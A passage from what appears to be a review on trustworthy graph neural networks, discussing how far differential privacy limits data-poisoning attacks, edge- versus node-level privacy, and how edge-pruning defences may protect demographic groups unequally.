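The protection weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records. At ε = 0.1, one record can reduce the attacker's cost by at most 10%, but ten can reduce it by up to 63% and fifty by more than 99%. The attacker needs at least seven records (ln 2/ε, rounded up) to halve the cost.

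An attacker who wants to cause errors can raise the expected error rate by a factor of at most e^(kε), where k is the number of poisoned records and ε is the privacy parameter. If the rate starts at 20% and ε is 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise it to at most 54%. With seventeen or more, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the attacker.

When δ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker still, and with enough poisoned records it no longer rules out a cost of zero. Ma and colleagues built attacks on two kinds of private learner. The attacks worked when they poisoned enough records, but they did less harm than the theory allows, so either the protection is stronger than the proof shows or better attacks exist.

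A fake account with 100 links counts as 100 records under edge-level privacy but as one under node-level privacy. Edge-level privacy also doesn't cover the account's features. The size of ε matters even more. At ε = 7, the value used in Fu and colleagues' comparison of private GNNs, a single edge could reduce the loss the attacker is trying to minimise by up to 99.9%. A model with edge-level privacy at that setting can therefore have almost no guaranteed protection from poisoning.

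### Defences that protect groups unequally

Robustness can differ between groups even if a defence applies the same rule to every node. Nodes with few links are easier to attack, so an attacker with the same budget will flip more predictions in a group whose members have fewer links.

Defences that delete edges between dissimilar nodes could widen this difference. If members of a minority have features unlike those of most of their contacts, the defence will delete more of their genuine links and leave fewer to outweigh hostile ones. It may also delete links between groups, which kept the gap in approval rates small in the averaging example from the fairness section. These are predictions from how the defences work, and could be tested by measuring accuracy under attack, with and without the defence, for each group and for nodes with few and many links.

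Guo and colleagues measured several aspects of trustworthiness in their 2026 benchmark of graph foundation models, but the models they compared differ in many ways. If the fairest model also performed worst when edges were missing, its architecture or pretraining data could be the reason. The PPFR experiments give better evidence of cause and effect because they change how one trained model handles fairness and links, then measure accuracy, bias and leakage again.
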